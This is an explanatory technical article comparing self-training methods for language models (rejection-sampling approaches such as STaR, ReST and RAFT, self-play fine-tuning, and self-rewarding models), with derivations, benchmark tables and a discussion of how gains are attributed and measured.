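# Self-rewarding language models compared with self-play fine-tuning and rejection-sampling self-training

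## The parts of a self-training loop

Self-training means training a language model on outputs that it produced itself. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and sampling means drawing an answer at random according to those probabilities. In self-training, a developer samples answers, picks out some of them, adjusts the model so that answers like those become more probable, and then usually starts over with the adjusted model. One pass through these steps is a round. (Papers also say "iteration", and some count from 0.)

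Self-training is appealing mostly because it saves human labor. People write good answers slowly, and few can write them at all for hard mathematics or programming problems, whereas a model can generate thousands of attempts overnight. Why this should work is less obvious. The attempts all come from the current model, so if training on them helps, something besides the attempts themselves must explain the gain.

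Self-training loops that imitate good answers and discard the rest predate chatbots. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a neural network to play the board game Hex by having it imitate the moves found by a slower search, a method they named expert iteration. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied a similar loop to written reasoning in *STaR* (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"), which *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses as its main baseline. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) built a version for machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*.

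Two methods also learn from the bad answers. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which trains a model to prefer a dataset's answers to its own. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that grades its own answers and learns from the grades. Each of these papers reports gains, but the methods differ in several ways, so the headline results don't show which difference matters.

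### One round, part by part

A round of self-training has four parts: a prompt, sampled answers, a selection signal and a training update. A developer can replace any of them while leaving the others mostly unchanged. For example, given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", the model writes four answers, two of which end in 408. A script compares the endings with an answer key and keeps those two. A training step then makes the model more likely to produce them.

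The prompts can come from an existing dataset, or a model can write them, as in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues. The number of answers sampled per prompt also varies. Zelikman and colleagues took only the model's most likely answer to each question, while Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, drew many random answers per problem. The selection signal can be an answer key, software tests, a reward model (a separate network that outputs a quality score), or a self-judge (the model in training, prompted to score its own answers). A filter is any rule that decides which samples enter the training data.

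Papers that otherwise seem to test the same thing can differ in details such as which copy of the model each update starts from. *AdaSTaR* (2025) distinguishes "resetting", where every round retrains the original base model on the newest data, from "accumulating", where each round continues from the previous round's model. Singh and colleagues used resetting and found that it reduced performance only slightly on the trained task and improved it considerably on tasks outside the training set.

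### The two training updates

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is plain imitation. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ (words or pieces of words), and $p_\theta$ for the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right],$$

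where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training answers. The loss falls when the probability of those answers rises. Going from 1% to 2% on an answer lowers its loss from about 4.6 to 3.9. Since all probabilities sum to one, everything outside the training set loses ground in total, but nothing in the formula singles out particular wrong answers to push down.

To filter the model's answers, Singh and colleagues multiply each answer's term in the training objective by a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, so wrong answers contribute nothing. Zelikman and colleagues identify a resulting limitation of the basic loop, which is that the model gets no training signal from problems it always fails.

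Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, needs a preference pair: two answers to one prompt, a chosen one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. It also needs a frozen earlier copy of the model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, as a point of comparison. For any answer $y$, take the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the frozen copy, and call the logarithm of that ratio $s(y)$:

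$$s(y) = \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The loss on one pair is then

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big),$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to departures from the frozen copy. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The push is stronger on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly.

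When DPO training begins, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. If training doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, the loss drops to about 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Yuan and colleagues used. The loss drops by the same amount if the chosen answer's probability halves while the rejected one's falls to an eighth of its starting value. The loss depends only on how the chosen answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer became more likely.

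Rafailov and colleagues designed the formula for human preferences, but it works with pairs from any source. In self-rewarding, the model writes both answers, and its grades determine which is chosen and which is rejected. The standard form of SPIN minimises the same expression, with the dataset's answer always chosen and the model's own answer always rejected.

### What comes in from outside

The table compares the methods. A reference answer is one that comes with the dataset, whether a person or another model wrote it.

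| Method | Where the good answer comes from | What selects it | Rejected answers used? | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration (Hex) | A tree search that the network guides | How often the search explored each move | No | The rules of the game and who won |
| STaR | The model's own reasoning, sometimes written with the correct answer as a hint | A match with the answer key | No | Answer key; about 10 worked examples |
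| ReST | The model's own samples, mixed with the original data | A reward model's score above a threshold | No | Reward model trained on human preferences; human translations |
| SPIN | The dataset | Nothing; the reference answer is always the chosen one | Yes, the model's own sample | A reference answer for every prompt |
| Self-rewarding | The model's own samples | The self-judge's highest score | Yes, the lowest-scoring sample | Human-written answers; seed judging data; prompts from another model |

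SPIN has no judge, but every pair it trains on contains a full reference answer, so the last column is not a scale from supervised to self-sufficient. When Chen and colleagues stress that SPIN needs no *additional* human-annotated data, they mean none beyond the dataset that supplies these answers. In their experiments, that dataset was UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by OpenAI's Turbo models, so a commercial chatbot wrote the chosen response in every pair. SPIN gets more outside text per prompt than STaR, which needs only the final answer to each question.

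Self-rewarding also depends on outside data and models. Yuan and colleagues began with 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge answers, keeping only judging examples whose scores agreed with human rankings. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model during training to decide when to stop. Their loop needs no outside judgment of each new answer, but that is a narrower claim than "the model improves itself".

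### Measuring the gain

On problems with a checkable answer, the usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. It is a special case of pass@k, which *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses to test programs: a problem counts as solved if at least one of $k$ samples passes the unit tests. To estimate it, one draws $n$ samples, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

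$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. At $k=1$ this reduces to $c/n$, the plain share of correct samples. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still uses pass@1 as its primary metric for generated code.

The two scores can differ widely. If 50 of 200 samples on a problem are correct, pass@1 is 25% but pass@10 is about 95%. Self-training can therefore raise pass@1 a lot without teaching the model to solve anything new, by making correct answers it already produces occasionally more likely. This is called sharpening when the model relies only on its own ratings.

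Open-ended requests such as "plan a week of dinners" have no answer key, so researchers ask a strong model to compare answers. The standard benchmark is AlpacaEval, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). The tested model and a baseline model (GPT-4 Turbo) both answer 805 instructions, and a judge model estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, so a model compared with itself gets 50%.

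Judge models give longer answers higher scores, which is a serious problem for self-training research in particular. Between the first and third models of Yuan and colleagues, the win rate rose from 9.94% to 20.44%, but the average length of an answer also more than doubled. Dubois and colleagues found that one GPT-4 model had a raw win rate of 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed.

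Their remedy is a regression. They model the judge's preference between model $m$ and baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$\text{logistic}\big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh(\Delta)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the standardised difference in length between the two answers and $\gamma_x$ reflects how hard the instruction is. After fitting the model, they set the length term to zero and recompute the average. The result, the length-controlled win rate, estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. The same concise-or-detailed trick now moved the score only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Agreement with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, also improved, from a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98.

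Length-controlled win rates only partly correct for answer length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the target length in its instructions changed. If two methods produce answers of different lengths, a gap of a few points between them could therefore still be a length effect. When one language model picks the training pairs and another grades the final result, the two may also share biases that people don't have, which no length correction would fix. Yuan and colleagues say this possibility needs deeper analysis.

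### Attributing the gain

Suppose a model scores 40% before self-training and 50% after. Some of the 10-point gain may come from training on its own samples, whatever their quality. Some may come from filtering the samples, some from learning from the rejected answers, and some from having the model, rather than another judge, evaluate the answers. The attribution question is how much each of these contributed.

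Changing one part of the loop while holding the rest fixed shows what that part contributes. Training on unfiltered samples measures the effect of the samples alone. Comparing a filtered set with a random set of the same size isolates the effect of the filter. Running SFT on the chosen answers, and then DPO on the same answers paired with their rejected ones, shows the effect of the rejected answers. Replacing the model's own scoring with an external judge (a separate model, an answer key or a test suite) tests the model's judgment.

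In practice, the effect of swapping one part of the loop is harder to isolate. Gulcehre and colleagues report that their translation model's average reward rose from 70.9 to 71.9 after training on unfiltered samples, and to 77.8 after four steps of filtering and fine-tuning. The additional gain of about six points may not come from filtering alone, because the filtered run also had more stages of training. The same reward model also filtered the samples and supplied the final score, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to that model rather than better translation.

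A deeper difficulty is that even with perfect experiments, the shares of the gain credited to each part need not add up to the total. Suppose a model starts at a pass@1 of 40%. SFT on the answers its self-judge rates highest leaves it at 40%, because it was already giving those answers most of the time. DPO on pairs whose chosen answer is picked by coin flip also leaves it at 40%, because the updates cancel out. But DPO on pairs labelled by the self-judge raises it to 50%.

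Removing the judge from the full loop lowers the score by 10 points, but adding it alone to the starting point does not change the score. The same is true of the rejected answers. The two contributions therefore sum to 20 points when measured by removal and 0 when measured by addition, while the actual gain was 10. Averaging the two measurements credits each part with 5 points, but this split is a convention. Papers more often report the removal test (an "ablation"), which makes every part look large when the parts depend on each other.

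*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which had a length-controlled win rate of 8.73%. SFT on the answers the model rated highest reached 9.58%. SPIN, which uses rejected answers but no judge, reached 8.93%. Self-rewarding, which uses both, reached 19.92%, a gain of about eleven points, compared with about one point for the other two methods combined. The comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effects of the judge and the rejected answers, because SPIN also takes its chosen answers from the dataset instead of from the model, and each figure is the best of four rounds.

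## Rejection-sampling self-training: STaR, ReST and expert iteration

Rejection-sampling self-training, the oldest kind of self-training, fine-tunes a model only on those of its own answers that pass a filter. The name comes from statistics, where rejection sampling means drawing samples from an easy distribution and discarding some so that the rest follow a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The first experiments used models that newer ones have long surpassed, so their scores are useful mainly for comparison with the baselines reported beside them.

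### Expert iteration

Expert iteration comes from board games, where a program can look ahead. Anthony and colleagues paired two Hex players. The "apprentice" is a neural network that looks at a position and immediately assigns a probability to each move. The "expert" is a tree search that runs 10,000 simulated games from the position, spends more of them on moves that are going well, and ends with a count of how often it tried each move. One round has four steps:

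1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position, and its move counts become the training target.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict those targets.
4. The new apprentice's probabilities steer the next search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger.

The fourth step matters a great deal. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one, whereas doubling the unguided search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. In each round, the apprentice can improve at most to the expert's level, so the loop stalls if the search stops finding better moves than the ones the network already prefers.

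The final program learned from the rules alone. It won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, then the most recent publicly released champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many. DeepMind independently developed the same scheme for AlphaGo Zero, and *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero, which also mastered chess and shogi, as using it too.

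The language-model methods mostly replace the tree search with a cruder step, sampling repeated attempts from the model and discarding those that fail a check. The attempts that remain serve as the "expert" output.

### STaR and its justification step

Zelikman and colleagues wanted a model to reason in writing before it answers, but most datasets contain only questions and final answers. They put about ten worked examples in the prompt and had the model write reasoning and an answer for every question. They kept the reasoning when the answer was correct. Otherwise, they showed the model the correct answer as a hint and asked it to justify that answer, a step they call rationalization. When the justification reached the right answer, they added it to the training data without the hint. They then fine-tuned the original model on everything they had kept, and repeated the process with the new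 model until accuracy stopped rising.

The STaR experiments used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with five options each, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| SFT on final answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
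| STaR without justification | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with justification | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the full method came close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. Most of the improvement over SFT on final answers came from the basic loop. Adding justification raised the score by 3.7 points and increased the share of training questions that supplied data from 69.7% to 86.7%.

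The GSM8K result is weak evidence for or against justification. The gain of 0.6 points is about eight of the 1,319 test questions, which is within chance variation, and the run with justification also lasted ten more rounds. Justified solutions covered only 0.5% of the training questions, so justification had hardly any opportunity to help.

Justification helped most visibly on addition, where it sped up learning. Accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round with justification. The model also learned sums of several lengths at once, whereas without justification it generally had to become good at one length before it made progress on the next.

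Later researchers were less keen on the step. Singh and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it produced many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) noticed the same tendency in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*. A model that has been given the answer can write it at the end of almost any argument. *EpiCaR* criticizes STaR as a whole because its accuracy gains often come with a large loss of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

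An alternative to hints is to sample more attempts at a higher temperature, which makes the output more random. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 and consistently got worse models, because more of the correct answers followed from bad reasoning. Singh and colleagues later sampled at 0.7 from the much stronger PaLM 2 and saw clear gains. Perhaps a stronger model more often reaches correct answers through good reasoning, but nobody compared the two set-ups directly.

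### ReST and RAFT: filtering by a score

A translation has no answer key, since many translations of a sentence are acceptable and some are better than others. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore filtered with a reward model that scores a translation given only the source sentence. ReST has two nested loops:

- In a Grow step, the current model writes many translations of each sentence (100 in the German-to-English experiment), and these join the original human translations.
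- In an Improve step, the developer keeps only translations that score above a threshold and fine-tunes on them. The next Improve step reuses the same samples with a higher threshold, for example 0.8 and then 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Raising the threshold makes the kept set better but smaller. Smaller sets make overfitting more likely, so each Improve step fine-tunes the previous model with a lower learning rate. Sampling takes the most compute, so several Improve steps reuse the samples from one Grow step.

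A second Grow step raised the German-to-English model's average reward from 77.8 to 83.1 out of 100. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps drawing fresh samples as it trains, reached 71.6 with about as much data as one Grow step. PPO also lost nearly 8 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while ReST's BLEU held steady.

Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the supervised baseline, but their ranking of the versions differed from the reward model's. They favoured a single Grow step, even though more Grow steps kept raising the reward. Gulcehre and colleagues also found that the reward model sometimes scored a translation higher when they repeated the sentence.

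*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), short for "reward-ranked fine-tuning", removed the threshold. For each prompt, it samples $K$ answers and fine-tunes on the one with the highest reward. Because RAFT only ranks answers to the same prompt, it isn't affected when the reward model scores one prompt's answers higher than another's.

The main test of RAFT used LLaMA-7B on a dataset of assistant conversations with human preferences. SFT on the preferred replies gave a mean reward of 0.772, and RAFT with $K=32$ raised it to 2.294. The main PPO baseline scored 2.077. When people compared replies to 100 prompts, they preferred RAFT's 66 times and PPO's 14 times, with 20 ties. Against a PPO run with a weaker penalty for departing from the starting model, RAFT won 44 times and lost 32. The comparison isn't quite even, because memory limits meant that PPO trained only a small set of added parameters,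 while RAFT updated the whole model.

Larger values of $K$ help, but with sharply diminishing returns. In separate runs, $K=8$, 16 and 32 gave rewards of 2.180, 2.251 and 2.329. If $B$ bounds the reward, the expected best of $K$ samples exceeds the average sample by at most $B\sqrt{(\log K)/2}$. Going from 8 samples to 32 raises this limit by only 29%, which is why Dong and colleagues repeat the loop with an improved model instead of drawing more samples from the old one.

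### ReST-EM and the number of rounds

Singh and colleagues simplified ReST for problems with checkable answers and called the result ReST-EM. They dropped the rising reward threshold because rewards are only 0 or 1, so every threshold in between keeps the same answers. They also left human-written solutions out of the training data.

They drew 32 solutions for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 for each of 2,342 introductory programming tasks from APPS. The larger of their PaLM 2 models gained 6.34 points on MATH and 6.4 on APPS, and it clearly beat the same model fine-tuned on human solutions. Part of that lead could have come from having several solutions per problem, so they also compared the two kinds of data on about 5,000 MATH questions with one solution each. The model's own correct solutions still made better training data than the human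 ones. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text closer to what it would write anyway.

With more rounds, accuracy on the training problems rose steadily, but test accuracy didn't keep pace. On MATH, test accuracy was 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second made the model worse. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the APPS training set is about a third the size of the MATH one.

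To test whether multiple rounds help more than extra samples, they also ran a single round on MATH with three times as many solutions per problem. It scored 40.3%, 1.6 points below three ordinary rounds. That margin is small, given that the experiments were too expensive to repeat. In another test, accuracy dropped slightly when they doubled the number of training questions from 2,000 to 4,000, which they said might be due to variance between runs.

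### Why filtering and imitating is reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise the average reward of its outputs. SFT on filtered answers looks like plain imitation, but it does the same thing. Let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ to problem $x$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. The model's solve rate on the problem, which is also its pass@1, is

$$P_\theta(x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

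To raise it, one follows its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which it increases fastest. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$,

$$\nabla P_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\,:\,y_j\text{ correct}} \nabla\log p_\theta(y_j\mid x),$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are fresh samples from the model. This is a policy gradient, the basic tool of reinforcement learning. Wrong answers have a reward of zero and drop out. What remains is the SFT update on the correct answers, up to a constant factor. Zelikman and colleagues use this argument to present STaR as approximate reinforcement learning.

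The equality is exact only while the samples come from the model being updated. After one training step, the samples come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and these methods take many steps on each batch. STaR and ReST-EM also restart from the base model every round, so from the second round on, even the first step uses samples from a different model. *ReST-RL* (2025), a descendant of these methods, uses filtering only to choose partial solutions as starting points. The model then writes new continuations and learns from them through reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

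Expectation-maximization, an older statistical method, accounts for a whole round instead of a single step. Singh and colleagues derive their algorithm from it. Take any distribution $q$ over the correct answers to a problem. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log P_\theta(x) = \log\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)}{q(y)} \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)}{q(y)}.$$

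The right-hand side is a lower bound on the log solve rate, and each round raises it in two steps.

In the expectation step, hold the model fixed at its current parameters $\theta_t$ and choose the $q$ that makes the two sides equal:

$$q_t(y) = \frac{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)}{P_{\theta_t}(x)}.$$

This target distribution is proportional to the model's probability times the reward. Sampling from the model and discarding wrong answers draws from exactly this distribution.

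The maximization step holds $q_t$ fixed and adjusts the model to raise the bound. Only $\sum_y q_t(y)\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ depends on $\theta$, and maximizing it is SFT on the kept answers. The bound equaled the log solve rate at the start of the round, so raising the bound raises the log solve rate by at least as much.

With unlimited samples and successful training, a round can't lower the average log solve rate on the training problems. This guarantee doesn't extend to other problems, so the drop on APPS doesn't contradict the theory.

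Suppose a model gives one correct solution a probability of 15%, another correct solution 5%, and wrong answers the remaining 80%. The target distribution gives the two correct solutions 75% and 25%, and the wrong answers nothing. The correct solutions keep their three-to-one ratio, and the target includes only solutions the model could already write. If the network could match this target perfectly, it would solve the problem every time after one round. Real networks match it imperfectly, and the training is more valuable for improving performance on other problems that the same skills help to solve.

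### Which problems supply the training data

The model in that example solves its problem one time in five. If a developer samples eight answers, all eight are wrong with probability $0.8^8$, or about 0.17, so at least one is correct with probability 0.83. The average number of correct answers is 1.6. The table gives the same figures for easier and harder problems. Its last column shows each problem's expected share of the kept answers if the training set contains one problem of each kind.

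| Solve rate | Chance of at least one correct answer in 8 | Average number correct | Share of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | 7.2 | 56% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 4.0 | 31% |
| 20% | 83% | 1.6 | 12% |
| 2% | 15% | 0.16 | 1% |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The easiest problem supplies more than half of the data, although the model has little left to learn from it. The problem with a 2% solve rate would teach the model more, but it usually supplies nothing. Drawing 32 samples instead of 8 raises its chance of supplying at least one correct answer from 15% to 48%, but the proportions stay the same, with the easiest problem still contributing 45 times as many correct answers.

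This effect is stronger in STaR, which uses only the model's most likely answer. If that answer is wrong on the problem the model solves one time in five, the problem yields no training data without a hint, however many times the developer runs the same model on it.

The tilt toward easy problems comes from pooling all the kept answers into one training set, which weights each problem by its current solve rate. Training on this pool raises the ordinary average solve rate. In the expectation-maximization derivation, every problem instead has its own target distribution with a total weight of one, and training raises the average *log* solve rate. Going from 1% to 2% counts as much on that measure as going from 45% to 90%. Both goals are reasonable, but early progress on hard problems counts for little in the pooled version.

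Developers have several ways to reduce the bias toward easy problems. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten solutions per problem. With 32 samples per problem, that cuts the ratio of solutions kept for the 90% problem to those kept for the 2% problem from 45 to about 16. Gulcehre and colleagues noted that a single reward threshold can leave hard sentences with no training data, so they tried keeping a top-scoring percentage of the translations for each sentence, but the results were similar. RAFT keeps the best of $K$ answers to every prompt, so hard prompts stay in the training data, but when all $K$ answers are bad, the model trains on the least bad one.

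Yao and colleagues return to the derivation and divide each kept answer's weight by the expected number of correct samples for its problem. On average, this removes the tilt toward easy problems. But a hard problem's influence then depends on one or two heavily weighted answers, which makes training noisy, so they also draw more samples for problems with low solve rates. Other things being equal, their basic rule makes the number of samples inversely proportional to the square root of the solve rate, so the problem with a 2% solve rate gets 6.7 times as many as the one with a 90% solve rate. They add a penalty that reduces sampling when the solve rate is close to zero, because such a problem may be too hard for the model or have a wrong answer key.

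They tested this on a version of RAFT with some refinements borrowed from PPO. A math model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 39.6% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 36.4% when every problem got the same number of samples. It also needed only between a quarter and half as many training updates, though the method draws additional samples to estimate the solve rates. A 7-billion-parameter model finished with an average of about 49.1% with or without the reallocation.

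This sampling doesn't help with a problem that the model never solves. Such a problem needs a hint, a stronger search, or progress on related problems that raises its solve rate above zero, as happened when a model trained with STaR learned addition one length at a time. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM's largest gains on MATH came on questions that the base model already solved between 25% and 75% of the time. This roughly matches the table, since easier questions leave little room to improve and harder ones yield few correct answers to imitate.

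## Self-play fine-tuning: learning to prefer reference answers

Unlike rejection-sampling self-training, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) doesn't need a filter. Chen and colleagues designed it for models that have already had SFT on a dataset and gain little from more SFT.

### One round of SPIN

1. The current model writes one answer to each prompt in the dataset.
2. The developer pairs that answer with the reference answer to the same prompt. The reference answer is always the chosen one, and the model's own is always the rejected one.
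3. A new copy of the model trains on these pairs.
4. The new model replaces the old one and writes fresh answers for the next round.

One prompt in the experiments was about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The reference answer began with a disclaimer about lacking current data, then named buses. The model's answer gave exact percentages, such as 55% by car, that were probably made up. A later version of the model began with a similar disclaimer and gave no percentages.

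Let $s(y)$ be the same log-ratio as in DPO, with the old model as the frozen copy. With $y$ for the reference answer and $y'$ for the old model's answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\lambda\,[\,s(y)-s(y')\,]\big)\Big].$$

This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. It needs no judge, because an answer's label depends only on whether it came from the reference data or the model. The label carries less information than in ordinary DPO, where it records which answer a judge found better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, point out that a reference answer may be only as good as the model's own, or partly worse. SPIN still trains the model to prefer the reference answer in these cases.

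Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game between two versions of the model. They look for a scoring function $f$ that gives reference answers higher scores than the old model's answers, and then for a new model whose answers score well, with a penalty of weight $\lambda$ for moving away from the old model. The best new model has probabilities proportional to $p_{\text{old}}\,e^{f/\lambda}$. If they consider only scoring functions of the form $\lambda s(y)$, the model that defines the best scoring function is also the best new model, so a single training run finds both.

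### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that the network can reproduce $p_{\text{data}}$, the distribution that the reference answers come from. Keeping the old model unchanged minimises the loss if that model already matches $p_{\text{data}}$, but otherwise there is some $\lambda$ for which keeping it unchanged does not.

The first half follows from symmetry. When both answers come from the same distribution, any pair is equally likely to appear in either order. A model that favours one answer by a margin $t$ therefore has an expected loss on that pair equal to the average of $-\log\sigma(t)$ and $-\log\sigma(-t)$. This average is never below $\log 2$, which the old model already achieves.

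SPIN's training signal comes entirely from the difference between the reference answers and the model's, which helps in attributing the gains. If a developer used the model's own samples as the reference answers, the model would on average have nothing to learn.

The second theorem gives the exact result of a round, assuming that training reaches the lowest possible loss and that the network can represent the result:

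$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The old model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the reference distribution gives them 0.2 and 0.8. A training pair then has B chosen over A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and A chosen over B with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In the remaining 32% of pairs, the two answers are identical, so they provide no training signal.

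The loss is lowest when the margin $\lambda[s(B)-s(A)]$ equals $\log(0.64/0.04) = \log 16$. With $\lambda=2$, $s(B)-s(A)$ is $\log 4$, so the odds of B against A rise fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. The new probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), halfway to the target in log-odds.

Smaller values of $\lambda$ give larger steps. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{data}}} = \Big(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big)\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{data}}} + \text{constant},$$

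so each exact round multiplies the remaining gap in log-odds by $1-1/\lambda$. The table applies this to the example, in which the target for B is 80%.

| $\lambda$ | Gap multiplied by | Probability of B after one round | Over many exact rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 30% | Approaches the target slowly |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | Approaches the target |
| 1 | 0 | 80% | Arrives in one round |
| 0.5 | −1 | 98.5% | Swings back and forth forever |
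| 0.1 | −9 | Almost 100% | Swings ever more widely |

When λ is below 1, the model overshoots the reference distribution. When λ is below 0.5, it overshoots so far that it ends each round further from that distribution than it started. The theorems therefore show that SPIN can stop changing only at the reference distribution, but not that it will reach it.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for most of their training and raised it to 5 only in the last round. Their released code also defaults to 0.1. Their benchmark scores didn't swing wildly, probably because two passes over the data at a low learning rate stop far short of the lowest possible loss. If so, the learning rate and the length of training controlled the size of each step at least as much as $\lambda$ did, and the formula describes the actual runs poorly.

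### The original experiments

The starting model was zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B trained with SFT for one epoch (one full pass) on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 dialogues. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from the same set and trained for two epochs per round. From the second round on, they combined the new pairs with those from the previous round.

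The main measure of progress was the average score on six tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face. These include GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Another measure was MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10.

| Model | Leaderboard average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 5.94 |
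| One more epoch of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | – |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | – |
| DPO on GPT-4-labelled pairs | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | – |

The average score rose by 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second, but by only 0.19 in the fourth. GSM8K and TruthfulQA accounted for more than three quarters of the total gain. Scores on MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) ended slightly below where they started.

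More SFT didn't have the same effect as SPIN. When Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraChat200k for three epochs, the second and third added less than 1%. A longer first round of SPIN couldn't replace a second round either. With extra epochs on the same pairs, the model's score levelled off below what it reached after writing new answers.

The DPO model in the last row started from the same SFT model and trained on about 62,000 preference pairs that GPT-4 had evaluated. SPIN was half a point behind it after one round and 0.8 points ahead after two. Running DPO on those pairs after the fourth round of SPIN raised the average to 64.05, so the two methods can be combined. The comparison shows that SPIN can do without preference labels, though it had the advantage of a complete reference answer to every prompt.

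### Who wrote the reference answers

Chen and colleagues describe the reference answers as human-annotated, but OpenAI's models generated them. The answers come from UltraChat, in which one copy of ChatGPT Turbo played the user and another replied, according to the paper that introduced the dataset, *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023).

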